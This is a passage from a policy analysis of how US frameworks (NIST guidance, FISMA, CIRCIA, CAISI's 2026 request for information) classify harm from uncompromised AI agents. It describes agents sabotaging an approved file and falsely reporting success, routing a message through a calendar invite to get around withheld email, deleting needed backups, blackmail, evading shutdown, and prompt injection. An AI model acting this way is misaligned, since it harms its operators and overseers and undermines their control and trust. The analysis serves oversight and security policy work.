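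Anthropic's quotation from the draft also omits NIST's next words, which qualify the deceptive behaviour as "based on programming or anticipated human validation". NIST apparently meant systems that deceive because someone programmed them to, or because they expect people to approve of the result. The shortened quotation therefore sounds slightly more like a description of a model with its own hidden goal than the full phrase does.

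Anthropic appears to have used current versions of the documents. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, lists the end of the consultation on 15 March 2025 as the latest event in its timeline for AI 800-1. The OECD added the March 2025 edition of Vassilev and colleagues' catalogue to its policy database in May 2026. Anthropic was still citing the July 2024 texts for secure development and the generative AI profile. NIST has promised to revise the profile as evidence of further risks emerges.

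Accurate citations do not establish that the documents share an assumption, however, and their answers to the questions that matter here differ:

| Document | Is the model a source? | Must there be an attacker or misuser? | Which harms count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 100-2e2025, Vassilev and colleagues | No, it is a target | Yes | Loss of availability, integrity or privacy, and the bypassing of limits on misuse |
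| AI 800-1, U.S. AI Safety Institute | No, it is a tool | Yes | Harm to public safety or national security |
| SP 800-218A, Booth and colleagues | Not among the examples | No | Harm from weak cybersecurity |
| AI 600-1, NIST | Yes, in general terms | No | Twelve kinds, from false content to environmental damage |

Only the documents on attacks and misuse fit Anthropic's description, and even these mention harm that AI can do without an attacker, in order to exclude it. The generative AI profile fits worst, since confabulation is one of its main risks and a model can invent a fact without anyone wanting it to. "Assumption" is therefore too strong a word, because NIST knew about failures without an attacker and expected other guidance to cover the risks that several of the documents left out.

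That expectation supports Anthropic's conclusion better than the supposed assumption does. The AI Safety Institute refers readers to the general AI framework and the generative AI profile for risks beyond misuse. Booth and colleagues recommend the same two documents for risks beyond cybersecurity, as well as others, including the catalogue of attacks. But Vassilev and colleagues' catalogue excludes failures without an attacker, and NIST had removed misaligned goals from the profile's risk descriptions. A security team that follows these references for guidance on an agent with the wrong goal is left mainly with the general framework.

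### Whether the general framework fills the gap

In its general framework, NIST asks organisations to judge AI systems by several characteristics of trustworthiness, including "secure and resilient", "safe" and "valid and reliable". The last two are not limited to attacks. The generative AI profile links confabulation to both safety and reliability. By the same reasoning, an agent that deletes backups its owner needs is unreliable, and perhaps unsafe, even though nobody attacked it.

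The framework also recommends that organisations have ways to override, disengage or deactivate AI systems that show "performance or outcomes inconsistent with intended use", according to Mondaq's *NIST Issues New AI Risk Mitigation Guidelines and Software*. For generative AI, the profile adds that they should set criteria for deactivation and review them regularly. These measures do not depend on the cause of the behaviour, so Gemini's replacement of an approved file with zeros would clearly justify action whether the model had made a mistake or pursued a goal of its own.

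Anthropic's statement that "existing frameworks have no category for a failure where nothing malfunctioned" is too broad if it refers to all of NIST's work, because the general framework covers much of this behaviour. The gap is mostly in the security documents, but part of it is in the general framework, because NIST deleted the reference to misaligned goals from that framework's generative AI profile.

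The coverage also lacks detail. The broad phrase "inconsistent with intended use" groups an agent that conceals sabotage with one that adds up a column of numbers incorrectly. An organisation can switch off both, but it has no terms for recording how they differ or for comparing its experience with that of other organisations. Anthropic asks NIST for such terms, but concedes that no definition could settle every case in advance. In the calendar invitation example, the user and the person who withheld email would give different answers about whether the outcome was inconsistent with the intended use.

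Which staff deal with the problem also matters. All four documents, like the general framework, offer voluntary guidance, and a company may give the security documents to one team and the general framework to another. If the team with the general framework treats the agent that deleted the backups as a reliability problem, it may correct the agent's instructions and restore what it can. It would have less reason to look for threat shifting than if it were dealing with an adversary, and might not notice if the agent began to shorten the backups' retention period instead.

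## The US legal definition of a security incident

The *Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014* (FISMA) gives US federal agencies duties, including reporting, when an event counts as an "incident". The definition of that term therefore helps determine whether an agency must report misbehavior by its own AI agent. NIST's AI documents do not require anyone to report what an agent has done.

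### Two ways for an event to qualify

Under FISMA, an incident is an "occurrence" that meets either of two tests, which lawyers call limbs.

| Limb | Statutory wording | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| First | "actually or imminently jeopardizes" | Danger is enough, if it is close |
| First | "without lawful authority" | Leaves out authorised acts, such as a planned shutdown |
| First | "the integrity, confidentiality, or availability of information or an information system" | Limits which harms count |
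| Second | "a violation or imminent threat of violation" | Someone or something must break a rule, or be about to |
| Second | "law, security policies, security procedures, or acceptable use policies" | Lists the rules, including an organisation's own rules on how people may use its computers |

Neither part of the definition mentions an AI model, but neither requires an attacker or a motive. "Occurrence" is broad enough to include a burst pipe that floods a server room. "Without lawful authority" is harder to apply to a source that could never hold authority. On a literal reading, the flood is an incident because it has no authority. On a narrower reading, the phrase covers only conduct that someone could have authorised. An AI agent is a difficult case because someone did authorise it to do something.

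### What an agency must do

The U.S. Code's *Federal agency responsibilities* requires each agency to have procedures for detecting, reporting and responding to incidents. The agency must reduce the risks before substantial damage occurs and notify a central federal incident centre. It must also involve law enforcement, its inspector general and its lawyers where appropriate. If the incident meets the White House budget office's threshold for "major", the agency has seven days to tell Congress. Its annual report must summarise the "threats and threat actors" behind each major incident, so an agency reporting one involving its own AI agent would have to decide what to list as the threat.

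Congress made the Secretary of Homeland Security responsible for the incident centre, and CISA, part of that department, receives the reports. The centre helps the affected agency, analyses incidents and warns other agencies. The Secretary can also issue binding operational directives, which are compulsory instructions to civilian agencies. A reasonably suspected security threat, vulnerability or risk is enough to justify a directive, even without an incident. If AI agents at several agencies deleted backups, the Secretary could order every civilian agency to withdraw its agents' permission to delete them before it was settled whether the deletions were incidents. The definition matters more for whether CISA learns of the deletions.

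Such an event would also be awkward to describe on CISA's reporting form. According to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026), the version introduced in November 2026 includes questions about whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider threat. It describes the activity using MITRE ATT&CK, a framework for classifying what adversaries do. "Insider threat" is the closest of the four categories for an agent using its own credentials, but CISA defines an insider as a person.

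### Whether permission is lawful authority

Suppose the agent that hid a message in a calendar invitation was working for an employee of a federal agency. The edit meets the first part of the definition only if it endangers confidentiality, integrity or availability, and integrity is the only plausible candidate. FISMA's definition of integrity supports this reading a little, because it includes authenticity and "nonrepudiation", which means that the author of a record cannot later deny having written it. The message appears to come from the employee, who did not write it. But an agent that sends an ordinary invitation on request also writes under its user's name, often in words the user has not seen, so by this argument much normal use would also endanger integrity.

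Even if the edit endangered integrity, the definition also requires that the agent lacked lawful authority. Anthropic says a properly deployed agent arguably has such authority even when it acts against its operator's intent: "The user granted calendar access, and the agent used it." FISMA's definitions do not include "lawful authority", so the question remains open.

The argument that valid access amounts to lawful authority depends on equating technical permission with authority, and for human staff the two often differ. A payroll clerk may be able to change any employee's bank details, but has authority to change them only when the employee asks. If valid access were enough, a clerk who redirected a colleague's salary would be acting with lawful authority, and the first part of the definition would miss many malicious insiders. Congress is unlikely to have meant that in a law about information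 security. A permission is better understood as evidence of authority, which other evidence can outweigh.

Anthropic's argument is stronger for an agent than for the clerk. A job description, training and custom limit the clerk's authority, but an agent may have only a task and a list of tools. If nobody expressed any other limit, it is hard to show that the agent exceeded one.

The argument that an agent had authority therefore gets weaker as the instructions against its action become more explicit. In the simulated laboratory, Gemini replaced a file to defeat a decision that the project lead had already made, so it had no serious claim to authority. The storage agent's claim is much stronger, because it had orders to cut costs and permission to delete, and nobody had told it to keep the backups. The calendar agent falls between them, because whoever withheld email expressed a limit, but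 only by leaving out a tool.

### Breaking a rule without an attacker

Anthropic quotes only the first part of the definition and concludes that the definition's tests do not fit this kind of agent. It does not discuss the second part, which requires neither a danger to data nor a lack of lawful authority. If the agency's security policy lets agents contact people only through approved channels, the calendar note violates that policy and is therefore an incident.

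The result depends on how the agency words its policy. A rule that agents may not use email would not cover the note, because the agent did not use email. Withholding the email tool without writing a rule might not count as a policy. The same problem arises with Anthropic's example of an agent that works out salaries from documents it is allowed to read. A ban on compiling pay data without approval would cover this, but a ban on opening the personnel system would not.

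A lawyer could argue that an AI agent cannot violate a security policy because policies bind only people. FISMA requires agencies to train their personnel in security policies and hold them accountable, and it has no equivalent requirement for software. An agency can avoid this problem by prohibiting an outcome, regardless of who or what causes it. For example, a policy could say that no backup may be deleted until a second person approves. If the policy binds only staff, the employee who deployed the agent may have violated it. In that case the event would still be an incident, but the agency might record the employee as the source rather than the model.

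Anthropic could also reply that a policy usually covers only what its author foresaw, so it would miss the unexpected ways in which agents cause trouble. An agency could try to cover everything by requiring agents to act only as their users intend. But then an agent that misread a request and booked the wrong train would cause a security incident. The second part of the definition is already very broad, since an employee who watches football at work may be violating an acceptable use policy. If an agency recorded every such lapse, it could easily overlook an agent that conceals sabotage.

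The second part of FISMA's definition lets each agency partly decide what counts as an incident, so the same calendar note could be an incident at one agency and not at another. CISA's totals would then reflect differences in agency policy as well as in how AI agents behave. Anthropic's request for more precise terms is therefore reasonable, even though its account of the definition is incomplete. US guidance of October 2026 has since added a separate term, "control incident".

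### How NIST's incident guide uses the definition

NIST's SP 800-61 Revision 3, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), quotes both parts of the legal definition in full. It defines "adverse events" as any events with a negative consequence "regardless of cause", including natural disasters and power failures as well as attacks. It covers only adverse cybersecurity events, and notes that it often takes further analysis to tell whether one is an incident. Organisations outside government may use the guide voluntarily.

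The examples are much narrower than the definition. Anthropic observes that all seven begin with "an attacker", though the words appear only once, in a line that introduces the list and applies to every example. The attackers flood a website with traffic, obtain an administrator's credentials, shut down industrial equipment, deploy ransomware, commit fraud through stolen accounts, exploit a new vulnerability and tamper with a vendor's software. Nelson and colleagues give no example of an event that qualifies only because it broke a policy. The examples do not restrict the definition, but an analyst unsure about an unusual event may well compare it with them.

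Anthropic's complaint about detection matters more in practice. It says the guide's advice focuses on unauthorised access, stolen credentials and unusual network traffic. An agent with valid credentials and the wrong goal may never produce any of these. But in a footnote Anthropic also lists deviations from security baselines, which are agreed records of a system's normal state. Monitoring for deviations could help, because if the storage agent had never deleted a backup, its first deletion might stand out. A calendar agent that had passed on notes since its first day would be harder to notice, because its notes would be part of the baseline.

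Microsoft made a similar argument in its filing to NIST. In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a roundup of more than 80 filings, Wallsten and Lam (2026) report that both companies consider FISMA and SP 800-61 a poor fit for an authorised agent that causes harm, and list this among the calls for updated definitions of an incident. If Microsoft means that authorisation takes an agent outside the definition, the second limb also covers that case, at least where an agency has a suitable policy.

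### The information-sharing law of 2015

Two other federal laws use narrower definitions. One, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, encourages companies and government agencies to share threat information. *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026*, by the law firm Hunton, explains that sharing is voluntary and that participants who follow the Act's requirements receive certain protections from liability. The Act's definition therefore affects whether a company can safely share what it knows about an agent, but not whether it must report anything.

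In that Act, the U.S. Congress defined a "cybersecurity threat" as an action on or through a computer system that could lead to "an unauthorized effort to adversely impact" the security, confidentiality, integrity or availability of the system or its data. The action need not come from a person, so an agent could be the source. But "effort to adversely impact" suggests that harm must be the aim. On that reading, Gemini's file swap fits, because Gemini was trying to stop an approved change from taking effect. The other two cases do not seem to fit, because the storage agent was trying to lower a bill and an agent that misunderstands which emails to delete is not trying to harm anything.

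One could read the phrase more loosely, as covering any unauthorised effort that has a bad effect, but the Act would still have no equivalent of FISMA's second limb. Congress instead excluded actions that solely violate a consumer's terms of service or licence, and actions that the First Amendment protects. The second exclusion could matter when an agent's harmful act is to publish something.

Congress has repeatedly extended the Act. It expired on 30 September 2025, and the first extension left the existing law intact, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026*. A further extension ran to September 2026. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a stopgap keeps the protections in place until 11 December 2026, and that banks, utilities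 and other industries want them to continue through 2035.

### The reporting law of 2022

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will require private companies in sectors such as energy to tell CISA about any "substantial" incident within 72 hours, and about any ransomware payment within 24, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026).

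CIRCIA takes its basic definition of an incident from the Homeland Security Act. In the U.S. Code (2024), that definition resembles the first part of FISMA's, including the phrase "without lawful authority", but has no equivalent of the second part. Anthropic's argument is therefore stronger against CIRCIA than against FISMA. If a power company's agent has lawful authority to delete backups, the company cannot treat the deletion as a reportable incident merely because it broke company policy.

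Unlike FISMA, CIRCIA also excludes near misses, meaning occurrences that "imminently, but not actually" endanger information or systems. If an engineer stopped an agent just before it wiped a control system, a federal agency could have an incident under FISMA, but a power company would probably have none under CIRCIA. Near misses are useful evidence about agents because they can reveal a harmful tendency before the agent does damage.

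Later in 2022, Congress amended CIRCIA so that its term "cyber threat" refers to a shared list of definitions in the U.S. Code. The more important change will come from CISA, which must issue a rule defining the companies and incidents that the reporting duty covers. Mascellino reports that CISA proposed the rule in April 2024, missed an October 2025 deadline and sent a final version to the White House on 1 October 2026. The rule was still awaiting approval on 10 November. Until it takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

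The law firm Wiley noted in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* that the rule's final text was not public and that companies could still press the White House about which incidents to include. CISA could use the rule to explain when an agent exceeds its lawful authority. It would have a harder time adding violations of company policy, because Congress left them out of the definition the rule depends on.

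### Which harms the laws cover

The table applies the three definitions to harms caused by an uncompromised agent. The agent is assumed to belong to a federal agency for FISMA, and to a company with a reporting duty for CIRCIA.

| Harm | FISMA | 2015 Act | CIRCIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing an approved file to sabotage a project | Covered | Covered | Covered if substantial |
| Deleting backups to save money | Arguable; covered if it breaks a security policy | Probably missed | Arguable |
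| Working out salaries from permitted documents | Arguable; covered if it breaks a security policy | Arguable | Arguable |
| Passing a message through a calendar invitation | Covered if it breaks a security policy; otherwise doubtful | Missed | Probably missed |
| Publishing a personal attack | Covered only if it breaks a relevant law or policy | Missed | Missed |

All three definitions can cover deliberate sabotage by an agent when there is no attacker. They apply less reliably when the agent is trying to help, or when its action harms someone without damaging data or a system. European Union law, by contrast, uses more than one threat model.

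CISA may not learn of a covered harm if the organisation has no duty to report it. If the laboratory in Gemini's scenario were a private company, FISMA would apply only if the laboratory was running the system for a federal agency. CIRCIA would require a report only if the final rule covered both the laboratory and the incident. Otherwise, none of the three laws would require the laboratory to tell CISA, even if it discovered the sabotage and corrected the file.

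## The January 2026 US request for information on agent security

On 8 January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) asked the public how to secure AI agents and listed the behaviour of uncompromised models among the risks. CAISI was called the U.S. AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. The security documents NIST had issued in the previous two years dealt with attackers, misuse and secure development.

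### What CAISI could ask for

A request for information invites comments but doesn't require them. Anyone could reply until 9 March. For its authority, NIST cited a statute that supports research and best practices for AI systems, "including their safety and robustness to adversarial attacks". It also cited its general functions of compiling data, sharing scientific information and helping industry improve its products. Because the AI statute covers safety as well as attacks, CAISI could ask about models that nobody has attacked. As NIST describes them, these powers don't let it inspect a company's agents or order changes to them.

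CAISI planned to use the answers in its evaluations and in voluntary guidelines. Wallsten and Lam, who reviewed the replies for the Technology Policy Institute, doubt that such guidelines stay voluntary in practice. Courts may use a NIST standard to judge whether a company took reasonable care, and government buyers and insurers may write it into their terms. If this general prediction about standards holds for agents, companies will have less reason to guard against harms that the guidelines leave out.

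The questions covered threats, security practices, assessment methods, and ways to restrict and monitor the environments where agents run. CAISI asked how to detect incidents after deployment, how to undo an agent's unwanted actions, and where existing cybersecurity practice might not suit agents. It also asked about agents' interactions with people who are not using them, such as the matplotlib maintainer whom an agent publicly attacked. No question was specifically about misaligned objectives, and the only example of a control on the model itself was better resistance to prompt injection.

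CAISI limited the request to agents that can make "persistent changes outside of the AI agent system itself". The limit depends on an agent's capabilities, so Anthropic's salary-guessing agent would be in scope if it also had tools for making such changes, even though guessing a salary doesn't require them.

### Three categories of risk

NIST set aside the risks that agents share with other software, such as faulty authentication, and divided the risks that come from the AI model into three categories.

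| Category | What it covers | What starts the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial attacks | Hostile data that the model meets in training or in use, including data poisoning and indirect prompt injection | An attacker |
| Planted backdoors | Models in which someone has intentionally placed a backdoor | Whoever placed it |
| Uncompromised models | Behaviour that may threaten confidentiality, availability or integrity anyway, for example through specification gaming or misaligned objectives | The model |

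The right-hand column is an interpretation, since CAISI does not use the term "threat source" in the request. But CAISI does describe a risk that "the behavior of uncompromised models may nonetheless pose", meaning one that can arise without an attacker being involved. NIST's 2024 draft profile on generative AI had attributed wrong goals to human mistakes, whereas CAISI attributes the risk to the model's behavior.

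Specification gaming and misaligned objectives are only examples, so the category also has room for plain error, such as the over-eager deletion of emails.

The category is narrower in the harms it covers. It includes Gemini's file swap and the deletion of backups. CAISI did not require that the agent lacked lawful authority, so the deletion would still count if the agent had permission, whereas that permission might exclude it under the federal definition of an incident. The calendar message is a doubtful case, and the public attack on the maintainer falls outside the category. CAISI therefore accepted the model as a source of harm without adding to the harms that information security already recognised.

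The request mentions uncompromised models only in its background section, so a hurried reader could have missed them. The summary at the top lists hijacking, backdoor attacks "and other exploits", all of which suggest an attacker.

The request brought misaligned goals back into a NIST document 18 months after the agency removed them from the risk descriptions in its generative AI profile. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, describes the request as part of the administration's effort to move NIST from evaluating existential risks to developing security practices and measurements. That may explain why the request treats misaligned goals only as a threat to data and systems, though CAISI gave no reason for limiting it this way.

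### The looser wording of the press notice

NIST described the categories differently in its press notice of 12 January, *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*. It moved data poisoning from the category for attacks to one for "insecure models" and did not mention planted backdoors. It described the remaining risk as models taking actions that harm security "even in the absence of adversarial inputs".

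This wording covers more kinds of harm, because "security" can mean more than confidentiality, integrity and availability. If the company withheld email from the calendar agent as a security measure, the agent arguably harmed security by getting around that restriction, even if it damaged no data.

The wording is also less precise than the formal request about the source of the threat. Suppose an attacker poisons a model's training data so that the model leaks customer records during ordinary work, without any trigger. The leak happens in the absence of adversarial inputs, but the attacker caused it. The word "uncompromised" in the formal request excludes this case, so the request separates the model from the attacker more clearly. It is also the text that filers were responding to.

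### Why misuse was out of scope

CAISI did not want feedback on people misusing agents to carry out cyberattacks unless it directly concerned the security of the agents. NIST referred readers to AI 800-1, its draft guidance on managing misuse risk.

The request could cover one break-in and exclude an identical one, depending on whether someone told the agent to break in. If a criminal tells an agent to break into a company's network, the request excludes the break-in as misuse. If an agent with a harmless task breaks in because that helps it finish, as in Krakovna and colleagues' traffic example, the request covers the break-in as the behaviour of an uncompromised model.

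### What most filers wanted

Wallsten and Lam count more than 80 substantive filings. The most common position, held by commenters including Amazon, Microsoft and several trade groups, was that NIST should extend its existing frameworks to agents instead of building a new one. Cybersecurity Dive reports that trade groups also asked for reference implementations (working examples for others to copy) and a map from any new guidance to NIST's existing publications.

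Indirect prompt injection was the leading concern. Two policy groups cited attacks that adapt to a model's defences and succeed more than 90 per cent of the time. Perplexity, CrowdStrike and others concluded that deployers should have at least one layer of fixed rules outside the model, instead of relying on the model to refuse. For example, ordinary software could block every payment above a set amount, regardless of the model's output.

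None of Wallsten and Lam's ten main points is about misaligned objectives. The closest are calls for new incident definitions and reliability tests. But their list of filings omits at least two that discuss misalignment, from the Future of Life Institute and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), so their roundup may understate interest in the subject.

If rules outside the model are preferred, a deployer may not need to know the source of a threat. A payment limit stops a hijacked agent and a misaligned one equally well. Anthropic makes the related point that the software around a model and the environment it runs in determine how much damage a failure can do. An agent confined to a scratch folder cannot delete the company's backups, whether the attempt originates with an attacker or the model itself.

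This is a good argument for putting containment first, but fixed rules stop only what somebody foresaw, and the calendar agent obeyed every rule it had. The source of the threat also matters after something has gone wrong. Blocking a malicious website helps if the site was steering the agent, but not if the model would do the same thing again on clean data.

Several filers also wanted human approval for high-stakes actions. Docusign gave the example of a million-dollar contract renewal that goes through without a checkpoint, which can happen without an attack. More filers were therefore concerned about harm without an attacker than wrote about misalignment.

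### Anthropic's case for new terms

Anthropic began its answer on threats with harm that an agent causes while acting within its permissions, and discussed prompt injection later. It called the agent itself "the central case" for systems that take consequential actions, and asked NIST for a shared vocabulary to describe such failures.

The filing's examples are milder than that phrase suggests. The agents that deleted too many emails, sent a message through a calendar and worked out salaries were all trying to do what the user had asked. None had a goal of its own, although models in Anthropic's blackmail study had sometimes acted against their employer. A vocabulary based only on the filing's examples would cover overreach and misunderstanding but be of little use to an investigator who suspects sabotage.

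Anthropic's proposed remedies have the same emphasis. The company trains its model Claude to seek clarification when a request is unclear, and reports that Claude does so on 16.4 per cent of turns in the most complex tasks, more than twice the rate in the simplest ones. It also recommends that agents pause before an irreversible action even if the user's instruction could be read as permitting it. Such a pause might have saved the backups, but it would be less useful when the model already has information showing that its owner would object.

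One example in the filing shows how hard it can be to identify the source of a threat. Many agents keep notes between tasks. An agent may save its own mistaken inference and treat it as settled, or an attacker may plant the same falsehood in a document that the agent summarises. Weeks later, the agent acts on the false note in the same way in either case. By then, any check on incoming material is long past, and the action looks like normal reasoning from trusted information. CAISI's categories would separate the two cases, but an investigator could tell them apart only with a record of where each note came from.

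### Princeton's case that unreliability is enough

Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, is about uncompromised models. The researchers expected most respondents to focus on attacks and backdoors. They argue that agents "need not be misaligned to pose a threat", because an agent that behaves inconsistently can do harm even if its goals are not wrong.

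The evidence comes from a study of 14 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and late 2025. The study included more than 500 benchmark runs, with five attempts at each task, and scored the results on twelve metrics in four groups. The groups are based on practice in aviation, nuclear power, car making and industrial control.

| Group | What the researchers measured |
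|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs succeed on the same tasks, take the same actions, take them in the same order and use similar resources |
| Robustness | How well the agent copes with failing tools, altered data formats and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, whether it separates successes from failures, and how good its predictions are overall |
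| Safety | Whether the agent keeps to set constraints, and how severe the harm is when it does not |

The Princeton University team found that agents often gave different results on identical attempts. Many handled tool failures well but made mistakes when someone reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. Most could not distinguish the tasks they would complete from those they would fail, and on open-ended tasks this ability had not improved in 18 months. Larger models were sometimes less consistent, which the researchers attribute to these models having more ways to approach a task. Calibration and safety had improved, but overall reliability rose only slightly while accuracy climbed steadily.

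Accuracy can hide the difference. Suppose two agents each complete 90 per cent of their tasks. One always fails on the same tenth, while the other has a 10 per cent chance of failing each time it attempts a task. A single run through the tasks would give them about the same score. Over five runs, the first agent's results never vary, but the second gives mixed results on about 41 per cent of tasks (1 − 0.9⁵ − 0.1⁵). A company can avoid giving the first agent the tasks it fails, but it can't do the same with the second, which could fail on any task.

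But five runs are too few to reveal rare disasters. An agent that deletes needed files once in 100 runs has a 95 per cent chance of completing five runs without doing so. The researchers think that autonomous work in areas such as critical infrastructure will probably require success rates of 99.9 to 99.999 per cent. If runs are independent, an evaluator needs about 3,000 in a row without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that an agent's success rate is at least 99.9 per cent, and about 300,000 for 99.999 per cent. The result holds only for work that resembles the test.

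The filing reports most of its findings as trends and comparisons, without rates that an assessor could enter in a risk table. The study predates the models of 2026, so it does not establish how reliable current agents are, but anyone can repeat the runs on a new model.

### Whether unreliability belongs in the same category

The Princeton University team gives the example of an airline agent that approves a refund on three of five identical attempts and denies it on the other two. The team calls this a security vulnerability because the agent enforces the airline's policy inconsistently. That stretches CAISI's wording, because a mistaken refund costs the airline money but need not expose information, corrupt a record or take a system down. Another of the team's examples, the deletion of a production database, fits the wording easily. Unreliability is therefore only sometimes a security threat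 in CAISI's sense, and a security team that treated every inconsistent answer as one would soon have too many cases to investigate.

Reliability tests can also miss a misaligned model, because a model can misbehave consistently. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the simulated laboratory's project in nearly every run. The Princeton safety metrics might detect this, but only if the evaluators had prohibited the file swap in advance and then noticed it despite a false report of success.

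CAISI's category thus contains problems that need different methods. Repeated runs suit an unreliable agent because they show how often it fails. For a model with its own goal, an assessor also has to allow for threat shifting and for the model behaving better during tests. The Future of Life Institute (2026) focused on such models in its filing, calling them a "synthetic insider threat", and linked to research on models that resist shutdown.

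Anthropic complains that existing frameworks have no category for a failure in which nothing malfunctioned, but car makers have one. The Princeton University team points to ISO/PAS 21448, a specification for situations in which every component works as designed and the vehicle still does something unsafe. NIST could borrow the idea for agents that overreach or misread a request. It would need more for agents that conceal what they have done, since cars do not misreport their own actions.

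### Filers who put attackers first

Frontier Model Forum (2026), a filing from an industry-supported non-profit that develops safety practices for advanced AI, lists "Rogue Action" first among four concerns. The Forum's definition covers unintended, harmful or policy-violating behaviour, which could include a model acting on its own initiative, as the name suggests. But the only cause the Forum discusses under this heading is prompt injection, which it calls a core driver of the risk. Its other concerns are disclosure of sensitive data, tampering with models and unsafe configuration. The filing does not mention misaligned objectives.

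Elsewhere, the Frontier Model Forum recognises that harm can occur without an attacker. It notes that agents can behave in complex ways nobody programmed, asks for work on reliability in high-stakes uses, and links to the Princeton study. Someone using its four headings to record incidents could enter the deleted backups under "Rogue Action", but would find no guidance there for cases without an injection.

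CNAS, a security think tank, gives attackers even more weight. In *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents*, Hayum, Egan and Withers (2026) distinguish trusted environments, where every input comes from a trusted party, from untrusted ones. The risks they still see in trusted environments are careless staff who paste in unchecked material, malicious insiders, web searches and shared memory, all of which are ways for bad input to reach the agent. Their list does not include a model that misbehaves on good input, as Gemini did when the people around it were legitimate colleagues.

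Hayum and colleagues also maintain that risk "is not an inherent property of the model", because two agents built on the same model can differ greatly in what they can access and who can access them. This is true of risk, but a model can still be a threat source when limited access reduces the harm it can do. They themselves recommend reading an agent's visible reasoning for signs of misalignment and having people authorise high-stakes actions.

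The paper's most useful addition concerns groups of agents. It cites an experiment in which models shared a limited resource, such as fish in a lake, and only two of 15 models managed it sustainably. No attacker was involved, and an agent that overfishes may be making a sensible choice given what it expects the others to do. The harm then comes from the interaction, so an assessor who examined each agent separately might find nothing wrong. CAISI's categories refer to models, so they do not clearly cover this case. The paper also predicts "cyberautonomy", in which agents can pay for their own computing, copy themselves and evade shutdown without a human in charge. It recommends that CAISI work out which capabilities would make this possible.

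*Public Comment Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, cites reporting on prompt injection and on state-sponsored hackers who used Google's AI to assist their attacks. The hackers' use of AI is the kind of misuse that CAISI had excluded unless it directly affected the security of agents.

| Filer | Main source of harm | Is an attacker needed? | What the filer asks for |
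|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Working agents that overreach, alongside attackers | No | Shared terms for such failures, and ways to measure security |
| Princeton University | Agents that behave unpredictably | No | Standard tests of reliability |
| Future of Life Institute | Agents with misaligned goals and legitimate access | No | Logs and long-term, partly covert observation |
| Frontier Model Forum | Mainly attackers, with some risk from configuration | Usually | Research on prompt injection, access and reliability |
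| Hayum and colleagues | Mainly attackers, with some risk from groups of agents | Usually | Research on agent interactions, and identity standards |

### The official summary

NIST summarised the responses in May 2026 in AI 800-5, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). It reports wide agreement among commenters that agents present novel security threats and that security concerns are holding back adoption. Commenters also agreed that the basic principles of cybersecurity still apply but need adapting. They wanted the government to offer guidance on implementation, help organisations share information and promote standards.

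The abstract of AI 800-5 does not mention uncompromised models or misaligned objectives, but it does not mention prompt injection or backdoors either, so the omission is poor evidence that NIST had lost interest in the model as a threat source. The phrase "novel security threats" could include all three categories. The agreement that Riggs and colleagues describe could also exist alongside deep disagreement about what the threats are, since Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum could both endorse every point in the abstract.

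Later work on incidents has been more explicit. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a May workshop with more than 400 participants. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which an executive order of 29 September directed US agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence". The report covers harms from malfunction and unintended actions as well as attacks and misuse, and it lists an update of NIST's incident response guide, SP 800-61, as future work. The project arose from a federal directive on AI, not from CAISI's request. The October guidance on control incidents, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), is more visibly connected to the request, because it repeats the request's description of an agent almost word for word.

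### The planned security controls for agents

NIST is also writing detailed controls for agents, as overlays to SP 800-53, its main catalogue of controls. A control is a safeguard, such as giving each user only the access they need, and an overlay adapts the catalogue to a particular kind of system. The project began with a concept paper in August 2025, before CAISI's request, and is the closest current work to the agent-specific extension that most filers wanted.

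NIST plans overlays for several uses of AI, including single agents and groups of agents. DHInsights gives office and coding assistants that act within a company's systems as examples of single agents, and describes the use of groups as several agents coordinating a complex workflow. In a January 2026 outline, NIST (2026) put the agent volume last of five and expected to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources.

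NIST's timetable appears to have slipped. The agency first aimed to issue a draft overlay early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025, then moved the target to between April and June 2026 in its January outline. When NIST updated the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, on 20 October, the page listed no draft for agents. It listed only the concept paper and the outline, which concerns predictive AI, such as software that ranks job applicants.

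The scope and method of NIST's overlays largely exclude the model as a source of threats. According to NIST, the overlays focus on protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and users, which is also how CAISI's request limits the harms it covers. NIST chooses controls by starting from the attacks in Vassilev and colleagues' catalogue, which excludes failures without an attacker, and matching each attack with safeguards from SP 800-53. The proposed template for a control has a field for the identification number of the relevant attack, and this field would be blank for a safeguard against misaligned objectives.

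NIST could still change the method, since the outline is a draft for discussion and the agent volume is the furthest from completion. Some controls proposed for predictive AI, including least privilege, event logs, continuous monitoring and fail-safe procedures, would help whatever the source of the harm. If NIST carries them over to agents, a company that follows the overlay might well prevent its storage agent from deleting backups. The controls would help less with the calendar agent, which used a permission it needed for its work, or with a group of agents that exhaust a shared budget although each stays within its limits.

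## The OWASP and MITRE lists of threats to agents

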